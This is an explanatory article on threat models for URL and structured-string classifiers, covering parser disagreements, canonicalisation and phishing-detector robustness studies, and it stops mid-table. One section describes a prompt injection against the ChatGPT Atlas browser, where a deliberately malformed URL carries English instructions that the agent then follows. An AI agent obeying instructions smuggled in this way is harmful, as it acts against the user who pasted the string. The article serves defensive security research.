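# Threat models and robustness for classifiers of URLs and other structured strings

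## What a threat model for a structured string has to fix

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, usually by rules learned from labelled examples. Security software runs classifiers on web addresses to catch phishing pages, on database queries to catch break-ins, and on PDF documents and executable files to catch malware. In an *evasion attack*, an attacker alters an input that the classifier flags until the classifier no longer flags it, without changing the classifier itself.

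Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) report in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* that, of more than 1,600 papers published on attacking machine learning in six years, only roughly 40 dealt with malware. A photograph still opens and is still recognisable after a few pixel values change, but a web address with a few changed characters may lead nowhere, or to somebody else's site.

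The difference comes from parsing. A parser is the part of a program that splits a string into components according to the rules of its format. *Parsing Millions of URLs per Second* (Nizipli and Lemire, 2023) describes parsing a web address (URL) as finding its components and normalising them where needed, so that the path `/./a/../b/./c` becomes `/b/c`. The *canonical form* is the single normalised spelling to which a parser reduces different strings with the same meaning. Parsing URLs is complex enough that Nizipli and Lemire's own parser has about 20,000 lines of code. A *structured string* is a string that has an effect only if a parser or a file format accepts it, such as a URL, an SQL query or a PDF file.

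Two programs therefore handle each string. The classifier inspects it, and the *consumer* (the browser, database or PDF reader) then acts on it. An attacker needs a string that gets past the classifier and that the consumer can still parse.

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. For structured strings, most of the difficulty is in specifying the capabilities, which means deciding which other strings the attacker could have sent in place of a given malicious one. Any measure of a classifier's robustness depends on that decision, and a wrong one can make the measure meaninglessly high or low.

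### Who controls which part of a URL

The Internet standards body IETF (2005) splits an address such as `https://login.example.com/account?id=7` into a scheme, an authority, a path, a query and a fragment. The authority starts after the double slash and runs to the next slash, question mark or number sign. Here it is just the host, `login.example.com`, but it can also include a user name and `@` before the host, and `:` and a port number after it. This address has no fragment, which would begin with `#`.

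The authority matters most because it governs the name space of everything after it. Only the owner of the host can decide what `/account` means there. Within the host, ownership stops at a particular dot. WHATWG, which maintains the URL standard for browsers, defines the *registrable domain* as a public suffix plus the one label before it. A public suffix is an ending, such as `com`, on a shared list called the Public Suffix List.

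| Part | In the example | Who decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | Standards bodies define the schemes; the writer of a link picks one |
| Public suffix | `com` | The registry that runs it |
| Registrable domain | `example.com` | Whoever registers the name and keeps it |
| Further host labels | `login` | The holder of `example.com`, at will |
| Path | `/account` | Whoever runs the server |
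| Query | `id=7` | The program behind the path decides what it means; anyone can write a link with another value |

`github.io` is on the Public Suffix List, so `whatwg.github.io` is itself a registrable domain, and other domains under `github.io` can belong to unrelated people. WHATWG warns against treating the registrable domain as a hard security boundary, because different programs hold different versions of the list.

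The owner of a registrable domain can choose nearly everything below it, and the standards protect that freedom. Nottingham's *URI Design and Ownership* bars outside specifications from giving a fixed meaning to a host prefix and, in general, from reserving a path prefix or a query parameter. This makes the words in a URL awkward features for a classifier. The word `login` in a host name or path may correlate with phishing in last year's data, but no rule ties it to a login page, and whoever put it there can remove it.

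### The admissible set

Suppose now that the example address is a phishing link: its owner has put a copy of a bank's login form on the page. The *admissible set* of this link is the set of all strings the attacker could submit in its place. Four conditions define it, and a string has to meet all of them:

- **Acceptance.** The consumer's parser accepts the string.
- **Purpose.** The string still does what the attacker wants. Here, it still brings a victim to the fake form.
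- **Reach.** The attacker can get to the string by changes that are open to them.
- **Budget.** The cost of those changes, in money, time or number of edits, stays within a stated limit.

Write x for the original string and P, M(x), R(x) and B(x) for the sets of strings that meet each condition. The admissible set is then their intersection:

A(x) = P ∩ M(x) ∩ R(x) ∩ B(x)

If a threat model omits purpose, the set of allowed attacks includes the real bank's address. That address parses, the attacker can type it, and it costs nothing, yet a classifier that calls it harmless is correct. If it omits acceptance, the set fills with strings that no browser will open. The threat model also has to specify which consumer must accept the string, because parsers disagree. Nizipli and Lemire describe a URL with a tab character just after the double slash. A parser that follows the browser standard ignores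 the tab, while a conventional parser built to the IETF's rules rejects the whole string.

The conditions do not include the attacker's knowledge, because it does not change which strings fool the classifier. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier will find one of those strings faster than an attacker who has to guess.

### Problem space and feature space

Pierazzi and colleagues developed a framework of this kind for software, and much of its vocabulary also applies to structured strings. They separate the *problem space* of real objects (files, programs, strings) from the *feature space* of numerical vectors that the classifier computes from those objects. The feature mapping φ takes an object z to its vector x.

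A toy mapping for URLs shows why it is hard to get from a feature vector back to a string. Let φ record the length, the number of digits and the number of dots. The example address maps to (38, 1, 2). The same address with `id=8` maps to the same vector, so the vector does not determine the string. Some vectors match no string, such as (38, 1, 40), which has more dots than characters. An attacker who has calculated the ideal vector for fooling the classifier may therefore be unable to build a URL that has it. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. The problem is worst when φ is also not differentiable, as is typical for software, because the attacker then cannot trace the classifier's gradient back to the object.

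Changing one feature of a real object can also change others. Suppose the attacker wants to add one digit and change nothing else, a shift δ of (0, 1, 0). Appending a 7 to the query adds the digit but also lengthens the string, so the actual shift is (1, 1, 0). Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra (1, 0, 0) a side-effect feature vector, η. If T is the change the attacker makes, the classifier receives φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η, and η may help or hurt the attacker.

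They require the designer of an attack to spell out four constraints:

1. *Available transformations*: the changes the attacker can make automatically, for instance adding parts but not removing them.
2. *Preserved semantics*: the old and the new object behave alike on a suite of tests. They use tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent.
3. *Plausibility*: a person who inspects the object takes it for a normal member of its kind.
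4. *Robustness to preprocessing*: the filters that run ahead of the classifier leave the altered object as it is. Formally, A(T(z)) = T(z) for every expected filter A.

Available transformations correspond to reach and preserved semantics to purpose, but the rest of the match is looser. Their scheme has no separate category for acceptance. When they describe an earlier attack on PDF classifiers, they treat the fact that a PDF reader can still parse and open the altered documents as a matter of plausibility. For structured strings it is better to separate acceptance from plausibility, because a program determines whether a file parses, while looking normal is a human judgment. Plausibility is part of the purpose only in some attacks. A phishing link may have to look normal to its victim, but a malicious database query usually has no human reader to convince.

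Preprocessing belongs with the classifier instead. If the defender puts every URL into canonical form before classifying it, the normaliser and the classifier should be tested together. An attacker then gains nothing by writing the host in capitals, because the normaliser converts `EXAMPLE.COM` to `example.com`. The equation in the constraint is also stricter than an attacker needs, since a filter may alter the string somewhat and still leave enough of the attacker's changes to fool the classifier.

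Budget is not listed separately among the four. In feature-space attacks it usually caps how far the vector may move, and Pierazzi and colleagues argue that such a cap is less relevant once the attacker works on real objects. Their experiment is good evidence for this. They transplanted code from harmless apps into Android malware, behind conditions that always evaluate to false, so that the new code never runs and the malicious behaviour stays intact. One of the two target classifiers had been hardened by spreading its weight over many features, which forces an attacker to change more of them. Every app that was modified successfully fooled both classifiers, though this result excludes apps on which the transplanting tool crashed and assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier. Even with these limits, the experiment shows that requiring more feature changes did not stop an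 attacker who could add features with little effort.

They also prove that an attack on the real object can exist only if an attack exists in feature space, under feature constraints that follow from the real ones. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. For example, the vector (38, 1, 40) might fool the classifier, but nobody can send a string with those features. A defender can use the contrapositive. If no permitted vector changes the verdict, no real object does either, provided that the permitted vectors include every vector the attacker's real changes can produce.

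### One letter in a host name

Many studies of strings skip the four conditions and measure how similarly strings are spelled. The *edit distance* between two strings, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. The distance from `example` is 1 to `examples` and 2 to `exarnple`, which has `r` and `n` in place of `m`. The *edit ball* of radius k around a string contains every string within distance k of it, whether or not the string parses.

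Such a ball around the label `example` contains 7 × 255 = 1,785 strings besides `example` itself, because any one of the seven one-byte characters can be replaced by any of 255 other bytes. *Internationalized Domain Names for Applications (IDNA)* (Klensin, 2010) restates the rule that a label in an ordinary host name consists of ASCII letters, digits and hyphens, does not begin or end with a hyphen, and has at most 63 bytes. Only 432 of the strings satisfy this rule. Some of those, such as `Example`, are still the same name as `example`, because case makes no difference in a host.

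Names can use 37 characters, namely the 26 letters, the 10 digits and the hyphen. Each of the five inner characters of `example` can change to 36 others, and each of the two end characters can change to 35, since a name can't start or end with a hyphen. Substitution therefore gives 5 × 36 + 2 × 35 = 250 new names. With insertions and deletions included, the full ball of radius 1 has 3,833 byte strings besides `example`, and by the same rule they yield 544 valid names other than `example`.

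Some strings that fail the label rule still parse when the label is inside a URL, because a single substitution can move the boundary between the URL's parts. In `login.example.com`, replacing the `p` with a slash ends the host early, so the browser goes to `login.exam` and reads the rest as a path. Replacing it with a dot makes the registrable domain `le.com`. Replacing it with an `@` turns `login.exam` into a user name and makes the host `le.com`.

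Each of the 250 names is a different name, which may be unregistered or may belong to someone else, such as a plumber with an honest website. If the original link was phishing and the altered one leads to the plumber's site, the correct answer has changed from malicious to harmless, and the classifier is right to change its answer too. An edit can also turn a harmless link into a malicious one. The neighbours of a bank's genuine address include names with `1` in place of `l` or `0` in place of `o`, which are among those a phisher would most like to have, and WHATWG lists look-alikes of this kind as a means of spoofing.

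The IETF's standard treats a letter and its percent-encoded form as equivalent, so in the path of the same address, `/account` and `/%61%63%63%6F%75%6E%74` identify the same resource even though they are 21 edits apart. A single edit to the host, by contrast, sends the visitor to a site with a different owner.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) surveyed the usual definitions of an adversarial example and found that most require a small change that alters the classifier's answer, but only assume that the true label stays the same. Their own definition adds an oracle, the process that supplies the true label, and requires it to give the original and changed inputs the same label. For PDF malware, the oracle can be a virtual machine that opens the file and records what happens. They show that the requirement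 can safely be dropped if the oracle is continuous almost everywhere, meaning that inputs close together under the oracle's own measure of distance practically always share a label.

The assumption that close inputs share the same true label is reasonable for images. It fails for host names if closeness means similar spelling, because a host's true label depends on who owns it and what its server sends. Measuring distance by ownership and content would preserve the assumption, but that distance couldn't be computed from the string alone.

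### Keeping the host or buying a new one

Two phishers with the same fake form can have very different admissible sets. One keeps the host and varies the parts of the URL after it. Since this phisher runs the server, it can return the form for any path and ignore any query, so every variant still serves its purpose. The changes take almost no effort. A single path segment of eight lower-case letters and digits allows 36⁸ addresses, about 2.8 trillion, all of them malicious and many of them more than a few edits from the original. The phisher cannot alter the registrable domain or what the defender knows about it.

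The other phisher registers a new host. This requires a fee and some time, and the phisher can't use names that others hold, but can otherwise change every part of the address and the history attached to it. The new name may be twenty edits away from the old one, because the phisher has no reason to stay near a spelling that the defender has already blocked.

The set of strings within a few edits of the known phishing link is a poor model of both phishers. It includes the plumber's site, which no phisher can use, and excludes nearly all the addresses that both could use.

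### What attacks show and what proofs show

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right under every change in a stated set. Computing it exactly would mean checking every allowed variant of every test input, which is rarely possible, so researchers look for upper and lower bounds instead.

An attack searches the threat model's set of allowed strings for one that fools the classifier. If it finds one, the input is not robust, but if it finds none, a better search might still succeed. The number of inputs that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on the number that are robust. A *certificate* is a proof, sometimes holding only with a stated probability, that the prediction is the same for every string in the set. A correctly classified input with a certificate is robust, but an input without one may be robust too, if the proof method was too weak to show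 it. The number of correctly classified inputs with certificates is therefore a lower bound.

Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 test URLs right. An attack fools it on 300 of those, and a certificate proves it robust on another 400. Its robust accuracy is then between 40 and 65 percent, because it may or may not be robust on the remaining 250.

Both bounds apply to the set of strings the researcher used, which often differs from the admissible set. If the researcher's set contains the whole admissible set, a proof over it covers everything the attacker can do, but a failure may not be a real attack, because the string that fooled the classifier may not parse or may lead to the plumber's site. If the researcher's set is only part of the admissible set, every successful attack is real, but a proof doesn't cover the attacker's other options. An edit ball is sure to contain the admissible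 set when the threat model limits the attacker to that many edits, as the certificates for text classifiers and executable files assume. But a phisher can register any free name, so a small edit ball overlaps the admissible set without containing it, and neither a proof nor a failure carries over to the admissible set without further argument.

A proof over too large a set can also guarantee errors. A certificate of radius 1 around a phishing host with the label `example` guarantees that the classifier will also flag all 544 neighbouring names, including the honest ones. The same certificate around the bank's genuine host guarantees that the classifier will pass every one-letter imitation as harmless. For detectors, it makes more sense to require only that malicious strings stay flagged.

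The robustness discussed so far is *local robustness*, which holds around particular test inputs. It gives no assurance about phishing links unlike any in the test set, and phishers produce such links when they register new hosts. *Global robustness* holds for every possible input. One such property is that changing only a URL's query never changes the verdict. A classifier that discards the query before processing the URL has this property by design, but it ignores any evidence the query contained.

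A global property is useless if it requires that no single edit to any string ever changes the verdict. A chain of single edits connects any two strings, so the classifier would have to give every string the same verdict. Restricting the property to valid host labels does not help, because the chain can consist entirely of valid labels. A workable global property must either cover only changes that preserve the true class or constrain the verdict in only one direction, for example by letting a certain change raise suspicion but never lower it. In a related result, Wang and colleagues show that a single unnecessary feature can be enough to prevent a classifier from always being robust in the oracle's sense. In a URL, the length of a query that the server ignores would be such a feature.

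## URL parsers that disagree about which strings are valid

A string belongs to an attacker's admissible set only if the consumer's parser accepts it. This condition is hard to check for URLs because two conflicting standards define them, and few parsers follow either exactly.

### A grammar and a repairing algorithm

The IETF's standard, RFC 3986, is built around a grammar, which a string either matches or doesn't. WHATWG's URL Standard is built around an algorithm that reads a string into a record (scheme, host, path and so on) and then writes the record back out as a string. Denicola (2026) draws this contrast while reviewing a list of differences between the standards that van Kesteren (2026), the WHATWG standard's editor, proposed as an appendix in July 2026. According to *dippy_gram* (Kallus and Smith, 2023), the main difference is that WHATWG specifies what a parser should do with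 malformed URLs, while the IETF leaves that to whoever writes the parser.

The address `https://example.org/foo bar` is harmless but contains a space. The scheme, the host and `/foo` all match the RFC's grammar, but the whole string does not, because no rule allows a bare space in a path. A parser built to the RFC might then report an error, stop at the space or encode it. The WHATWG algorithm replaces the space with `%20` and continues to the end, producing `https://example.org/foo%20bar`, which matches the grammar. The space counts as a "validation error" under the WHATWG standard, but such an error doesn't stop the parser, and van Kesteren's draft notes that software seldom reports one. Even within this one standard, then, a "valid" URL could mean one without validation errors or one that the parser can turn into a record.

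The two standards differ in other ways too:

| String | RFC 3986 grammar | WHATWG algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| `https://example.org/foo bar` | No match | `https://example.org/foo%20bar` |
| `http:example.com/` | Match, but with no host | `http://example.com/` |
| `http:///path` | Match, with an empty host | `http://path/` |
| `http://example.com:70000/` | Match | Failure, because ports stop at 65535 |
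| `https://example.com/%` | No match | The same string, unchanged |

The port example shows that the WHATWG algorithm is sometimes the stricter of the two. Both standards accept `http:example.com/`, but it has a host under only one of them.

The result can also depend on where the string appears. A browser resolves a link against the address of the page that contains it, known as the base URL. *undue base url influence* (Van Kesteren, 2024) gives the example of `https:test`. With no base URL, or on a page at `http://example/`, it becomes `https://test/`. On a page at `https://example/`, it becomes `https://example/test`. A mail filter that parses the link alone would therefore check the host `test`, even if the link is on the second page and the browser visits `example`.

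### Testing parsers against each other

Ajmani, Koishybayev and Kapravelos compared eight URL parsers in *yoU aRe a Liar*. The parsers were Chrome's, the download tool cURL's, and six from programming libraries. They took 1,445 URLs from the parsers' own test suites, ran them through other parsers and compared the components that came out. They ignored cosmetic differences, such as capital letters in a host name, and counted 4,262 inconsistencies. Of these, 56 percent were in the scheme, host or port, which browsers use to decide whether one page may read another's data.

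That total doesn't estimate how often ordinary links cause trouble, because test suites collect edge cases on purpose, one awkward URL can produce several inconsistencies, and the count includes cases where a parser returned an error. The study does show that parsers that follow the same standard can still disagree. Ajmani and colleagues list both Chrome and the JavaScript library whatwg-url as WHATWG parsers, yet Chrome's parser differed on 440 of the 497 URLs from whatwg-url's test suite. Some of that gap may not exist in the browser, because Chrome puts URLs into canonical form in a separate step. The researchers found URLs that Chrome's parsing library got wrong but the browser got right.

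The most dangerous disagreements are about the host. Kallus and Smith give the example `http://e.vil\@go.od`. The widely used Python library urllib3 ends the host at the backslash and returns `e.vil`. The urllib module in Python's standard library treats everything before the `@` as a user name and returns `go.od`. Both standards forbid a backslash in a user name, but many parsers don't enforce the rule.

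Kallus and Smith found their examples with a fuzzer, a program that tests other programs on many generated inputs to expose faults. Theirs starts with 200 URLs from the test suite of WebKit, Safari's browser engine, and feeds each one to six Python parsers while tracing which parts of their code run. It discards any URL whose combination of traces has already occurred. If the parsers disagree about whether to accept a remaining URL or about its components, the fuzzer reports the URL. If they agree, it inserts, deletes or replaces bytes, or replaces a whole grammatical component, and tries the altered URL.

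One reported string, `.://example.com`, is malformed because a scheme must start with a letter, but all six parsers accept it. Three return `example.com` as the host, urllib3 returns `.`, and another treats the entire string as a path. The sixth returns a record with every field empty. Developers have since patched four of the bugs that Kallus and Smith reported, two of them in Python's standard library. Kallus and Smith call their results preliminary. They don't give a count of distinct faults because they can't yet tell automatically when two URLs expose the same bug.

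Parsers can also agree in accepting an invalid URL. All six parsers accept `http://|.com`, although both standards forbid `|` in a host. A defender who uses a standard to define valid URLs will therefore exclude strings that real programs accept.

In *Equivocal URLs*, Reynolds, Bates and Bailey (2022) compared widely used URL parsers, found that every one departed from the standards, and sorted thousands of differences into seven pitfalls. They call a URL equivocal if it makes clients with different parsers send requests to different hosts. Using such URLs, they evaded the URL classifiers of Google Safe Browsing and VirusTotal, two services that check links for malicious content. Reynolds's doctoral thesis, *URL location ambiguity* (2022), which covers more than a dozen parsers, reports that equivocal URLs can also cause false positives when the classifier and the client use different parsers.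 An attack gets through when the classifier extracts a harmless host but the browser goes to a malicious one, and the classifier blocks a harmless visit when the hosts are the other way round.

### A filter that rejects and a parser that repairs

In January 2026, contributors to WHATWG's public repository argued about whether the standard's repairs are a security problem. RelunSec (2026) was concerned about server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address the attacker can't reach directly. In RelunSec's example, a filter rejects `http:127.0.0.1/` as malformed, a parser then repairs it to `http://127.0.0.1/`, which refers to the server itself, and the request succeeds. RelunSec asked for a strict parsing mode that refuses such strings and for a warning in the standard.

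Van Kesteren asked why a string that the filter had rejected would reach the parser. The objection is fair for the example as RelunSec wrote it, because a filter that blocks whatever it can't parse would have stopped the request. But the attack works against a filter that only looks for forbidden hosts. Such a filter may find no host in `http:127.0.0.1/` to compare with its list, and so let the string through.

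Ajmani and colleagues built a small proof of concept with this weakness, a PHP program meant to block downloads from `evil.com`. When it receives `https:///evil.com`, with three slashes, its own parser finds no host to check, so it passes the URL to the download tool cURL, which ignores the extra slash and contacts `evil.com`.

In a second reply, van Kesteren wrote that he would never filter unparsed input and would use the same parser throughout a system. Where that isn't possible, he recommended normalising URLs in a way that suits the system. RelunSec answered that filters often work on the raw string and that real systems mix parsers. Snell (2026) considered the behaviour well defined and thought applications should do any further validation themselves. Van Kesteren doubted that more modes would help, and in April he closed the issue as not planned.

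A stricter parser would help if the filter blocks every string that fails to parse, because fewer odd strings would reach the next program and be misread. It would make the filter less safe if strings that fail to parse are let through, since more strings would then fail and pass unblocked.

People who agree to use a single parser may still disagree about which one. Van Kesteren criticised cURL for following neither standard and called its lenient handling of bad input a huge security issue, though he said attackers seemed not to have exploited it much. Daniel Stenberg, cURL's lead developer, also wants each system to use fewer parsers. In *Don't mix URL parsers* (2022), he recommends that programs that already download through cURL's library also use its parser, which the project has offered separately since 2018.

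### When a rejected URL becomes an instruction

Browser address bars add another difficulty because people also type text that isn't a complete URL. Kallus and Smith point out that `tel:911` is a telephone number with the scheme `tel`, while `localhost:911` is a host and port without a scheme. A grammar that accepts both forms is ambiguous. Conventional browsers usually run a web search for text that isn't an address.

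OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, can pass text from its address bar to an AI agent that acts on the user's behalf. *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 24 October 2025) described an attack that exploits this. The attacker writes a string that starts with `https:` and a plausible domain but is malformed so that it won't parse, for example with a space between the slashes. The rest of the string is an instruction in ordinary English. A user copies the string, perhaps from a button labelled "Copy link", and pastes it into the address bar. Because it fails URL validation, Atlas treats the whole string as a prompt from the user, with fewer safety checks. In Jordà's demonstration, the agent opened a website named in the string.

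The evidence is one demonstration by the security company NeuralTrust, which published it the day it confirmed the flaw and gave no success rate. Neither its report nor SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Is Vulnerable to Jailbreaks* includes a response from OpenAI or mentions a fix. Jordà recommends that browsers never switch silently from navigation to prompting and that they let the user choose between the two.

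This attack works because the string fails to parse as a URL, so a threat model that admits only valid URLs would exclude it. The consumer here is the whole address bar, including whatever it does with input that the URL parser rejects.

### Validity for a particular consumer

To write the acceptance condition exactly, let p be the consumer's parser in a stated version, and b the base URL. The set of accepted strings is then

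P = { s : p(s, b) ≠ failure }

If the consumer also acts on strings that its URL parser refuses, as Atlas did, p has to include that fallback.

A parser's version matters because parsers change. WebKit gives the example of a link written `https:/webkit.org`, with one slash, on a page at `https://example.org/`. The link led to `https://webkit.org` until WebKit brought its parser closer to the WHATWG standard, after which it led to `https://example.org/webkit.org`. Naming the programming language isn't enough to identify the parsing rules either. According to PHP.Watch's *PHP 8.5 RFC*, PHP 8.5 added an interface that supports both RFC 3986 and WHATWG URLs.

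The purpose condition also depends on p, because the consumer's reading of the host determines where the victim ends up. If the classifier uses a different parser, q, it judges a site that the victim won't visit whenever q and p return different hosts. Neither better training nor a proof that small edits leave the verdict unchanged can correct this, because even a perfect judgement would be about the wrong site. The classifier should receive p(s, b), the record that the consumer will act on. A browser can easily do this by passing its own parsed URL to the classifier, but a mail gateway can't because it doesn't know which program will open the link.

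### What canonicalisation removes

A defender who can't use the consumer's own record can convert every URL to canonical form before classifying it. Lawrence (2026), who works on Microsoft Defender, argues in *Guidelines for URL Storage and Comparison* that security software needs one consistent function for this conversion. The function would take any byte sequence that some client treats as a URL, including badly encoded ones, and return a single form for all later matching.

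A function that reduces URLs to a canonical form removes much of the attacker's freedom. It maps `127.0.0.2`, `127.2`, `0177.0.0.2`, `0x7f000002` and `2130706434` to the same address. It also maps `https://example.com:443/` and `https://example.com/` to the same URL, because 443 is the default port for `https`. A classifier that receives only the canonical form gives equivalent spellings the same verdict. This holds for every URL, regardless of how the classifier was trained.

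But the merged strings must have the same effect, and whether they do can depend on the server. Under web standards, `/PaTH` and `/path` are different resources, but Lawrence notes that most servers return the same content for both. If the canonical form preserves case, an attacker on such a server can write one page's URL in many ways, but lowercasing everything merges pages that may differ on other servers. Lawrence therefore wants comparison functions that work both with and without the usual server normalisations.

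Clients also differ in the bytes they send. Older Windows components may encode the query in the system's regional character set instead of the standard UTF-8, and the result can depend on where the user typed the address. Chromium accepts URLs of up to 2 MB for navigation, but various Windows components accept at most 2,083 characters and some security software accepts at most about 4,096, so an attacker can write a URL that the browser opens but the security software does not process.

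Merging too many distinct URLs into one form creates a different weakness. Some software masks apparent personal data in URLs before sending them for analysis, such as by replacing the digits of a phone number with `X`. An attacker can put something that looks like a phone number in the path and have the server return a harmless page whenever the number is missing. An automated checker that visits the masked URL then sees the harmless page, while a victim who visits the original URL gets the malicious one.

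### Several consumers behind one classifier

A gateway that protects both browsers and Python programs might receive the earlier example, `http://e.vil\@go.od`. A WHATWG parser turns it into the canonical string `http://e.vil/@go.od`. If the gateway classifies the canonical string but forwards the original, a program that uses urllib will still go to `go.od`, which the classifier never examined. If the gateway forwards the canonical string, both browsers and Python programs will go to `e.vil`. In this case canonicalisation protects the recipients only if they receive the canonical string.

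A URL may remain ambiguous even after a parser rewrites it. The WHATWG algorithm leaves `https://example.com/%` unchanged, but this URL doesn't match the RFC grammar, so a parser built to the RFC may reject it or repair it in its own way. The Moisrex (2026), another participant in the January discussion, suggested that servers should usually accept a URL only if parsing leaves it unchanged. This rule would exclude every string that the parser has to repair, but `https://example.com/%` would pass. The rule would also reject `https://example.com`, because the WHATWG parser adds a final slash. A server can reasonably require other programs to send the canonical form, but a mail filter that applied the rule would block many legitimate links.

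A gateway that can't rewrite links can parse each link with every consumer's parser and flag the link if any of the resulting URLs is malicious. The accepted set is then the union of the individual parsers' sets, P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ. This works only while the list of parsers is complete and up to date, and one new application can make it incomplete. The gateway could instead block every string on which the known parsers disagree about the host. That would block `http://e.vil\@go.od` without classifying either site, but it would also block some URLs that people innocently mistyped. We can't estimate how many from Ajmani and colleagues' counts, because their URLs came from test suites rather than ordinary traffic.

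## Phishing URL detectors and language models tested with addresses an attacker could use

A classifier that receives the right host must still label it as trustworthy or not. Many phishing detectors use only the URL string, because this is quick and doesn't require opening a dangerous page. A fair test of such a detector needs addresses that a phisher could obtain.

### Imitations of well-known names

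Sabir, Babar and colleagues (2020) built URLBUG, a generator of imitation addresses, and used it to test 50 detectors in *Reliability and Robustness analysis of Machine Learning based Phishing URL Detectors*. URLBUG starts from 27,467 genuine URLs, which the researchers collected by crawling the sites of the 100 most frequent phishing targets, including Netflix and PayPal. They kept only pages with a form, since phishers want people to enter their passwords.

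URLBUG alters the domain by misspelling the brand's name, as in `steamp0wered.com`, or by joining it to a related word, as in `netflix-hd.com`. It finds related words in a table of word vectors computed from web text. It can also add the brand's name or an executable file's extension to the path of such an address. Alternatively, it can keep the domain's name and replace its ending, as in changing `google.com` to `google.icu`. Generating the addresses takes 23 milliseconds per genuine URL on an ordinary computer and requires no access to a detector.

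The generated addresses must meet three constraints. Their syntax must be valid under RFC 3986. They must contain the target's name, or their edit distance from the genuine URL must be less than 10 percent of its length. The domain must also be available for registration, which Sabir and colleagues checked with the registrar GoDaddy. These constraints correspond to acceptance, purpose and reach in the definition of the admissible set, and the registration price serves as the budget.

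In practice the constraints are imprecise. Domain names can begin with a digit, as `3m.com` does, but URLBUG discards `2netflix.com` for doing so. For misspellings, the experiments replace the 10 percent limit with an edit distance of exactly 1. One of the published examples, `store.stemopowered.com`, is two edits from the genuine host, so it meets the 10 percent limit but not the stricter one. Another, `store.poweredsteam.com`, meets neither and doesn't contain the target's name. Resemblance is also only a proxy for whether an address would fool a person, and Sabir and colleagues leave tests with human readers to later work.

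### What the names cost and who owns them

The median price of a generated name was $11.99 a year. Sabir and colleagues list individual prices from an earlier round of the study, which covered 41 detectors and in which `centralbankofindia.club` cost $0.99 and `manage.cloud` cost $19,999.99. Both names keep the brand's name and change only the ending, so edit distance would be a poor guide to what an attacker can afford. The number of URLs would also be a poor guide, because URLBUG produced 1,742,242 valid URLs but only 34,441 different host names, or about 50 URLs for each name a phisher would have to buy.

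About 13 percent of the generated addresses were already registered. Sabir and colleagues state that 63.94 percent of these "were used for malicious purposes", but that figure includes addresses that brand owners had registered to keep them from phishers and addresses that only redirected visitors elsewhere. A detector that classifies a look-alike address owned by the brand as safe is correct, because the true label depends on who owns the address.

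The detectors were tested on 30,000 generated URLs whose domain names nobody had registered, so none led to a phishing page at the time. Labeling them "phishing" assumes that a buyer would use the name for phishing, which is reasonable for a name like `netflix-hd.com`.

Somebody later registered at least one of the host names that URLBUG had generated. `go-chase.com` was registered on 14 March 2020 and was on seven blacklists two weeks later. Sabir and colleagues also submitted 20,000 generated host names to Google Safe Browsing, which flagged two. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that the attack works in practice, because a service that looks for phishing pages can't find one at an address without a page.

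### Why the detectors failed

Sabir and colleagues summarise each detector's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP and FN be the numbers of phishing URLs that the detector catches and misses, and TN and FP the numbers of legitimate URLs that it passes and wrongly flags. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector whose predictions are unrelated to the true class scores 0. The median score of the 50 detectors fell from 0.92 on ordinary data to 0.02 on URLBUG's data.

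With 100 phishing URLs and 100 legitimate ones, a detector that classifies 96 of each correctly scores 0.92. One that flags 33 of the phishing URLs and 31 of the legitimate ones scores 0.02. A low score therefore means that the detector flags phishing URLs hardly more often than legitimate ones, though it may still catch some phishing URLs.

In the round with 41 detectors, the 35 conventional detectors had an average accuracy of 95 percent on ordinary data, and the six neural networks had 98 percent. Both groups missed about two thirds of the imitations. Detectors based on simple counts, such as the URL's length and number of special characters, missed the fewest, at 59 percent, and would have ranked as the most robust in a test that counted only missed attacks. But they also flagged 40 percent of the genuine URLs that URLBUG had started from.

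The detectors had learned to associate certain words with phishing. Every model flagged the genuine address `http://www.netflix.com/login` as phishing. Two of the three detectors that Sabir and colleagues examined more closely missed under 5 percent of the Netflix imitations, but all three missed more than 94 percent of the imitations of Wish, an online shop that phishers copy less often. The most likely reason is that `netflix` and `login` are common in the phishing half of the training data. A detector that associates these words with phishing will catch many Netflix imitations but also flag the real site.

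Misspellings got past the detectors at a median rate of 97 percent, compared with 38 percent for brand names joined to a related word with a hyphen.

URLBUG derives its addresses from genuine pages, whereas the phishing URLs in the ordinary data came from blacklists, so the "before" and "after" figures describe two different populations of phishing URLs. None of these results therefore measure local robustness, which concerns variations on phishing links that a detector already catches. The starting point seems to matter a lot. In Sabir and colleagues' comparison, the six neural networks missed 68 percent of URLBUG's addresses but 14 percent of those from DeepPhish, an earlier generator that starts from phishing URLs.

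### Changing a link that the detector already catches

*Adversarial Attacks on Featureless Deep Learning Malicious URLs Detection* (Rasheed, Khan and colleagues, 2021) measures local robustness by searching for the smallest change to a malicious URL that makes a detector classify it as benign. The attacker can't see inside the detector but can submit URLs and observe the response. A scoring function estimates how much each part of the URL affects the verdict, and a greedy search uses the scores to choose one change at a time. Greedy search is fast, but it can miss a smaller set of changes that would also work, so it may overstate the number an attacker needs.

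The attack targeted three convolutional networks, which recognise short patterns in a sequence. One used characters, one used words and one used both. The attack cut the accuracy of the best network by more than 56 percent.

Rasheed and colleagues observe that an attacker can freely replace every part of a URL except the registered domain name, so their attack suits a phisher who keeps the same host.

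In *URLTran*, Maneriker, Stokes and colleagues trained a phishing detector on about a million URLs from Microsoft's browsers and tested it with new addresses made from legitimate ones. The detector is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models. For the adversarial test, they replaced one character of a benign domain with a Latin or Cyrillic look-alike, or put hyphens between its words, so that `bankofamerica.com` became `bank-of-america.com`. They also reordered the parameters in some queries, a harmless change that should not affect the label.

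| Test | Starting point | Who would own the result | Reported checks |
|---|---|---|---|
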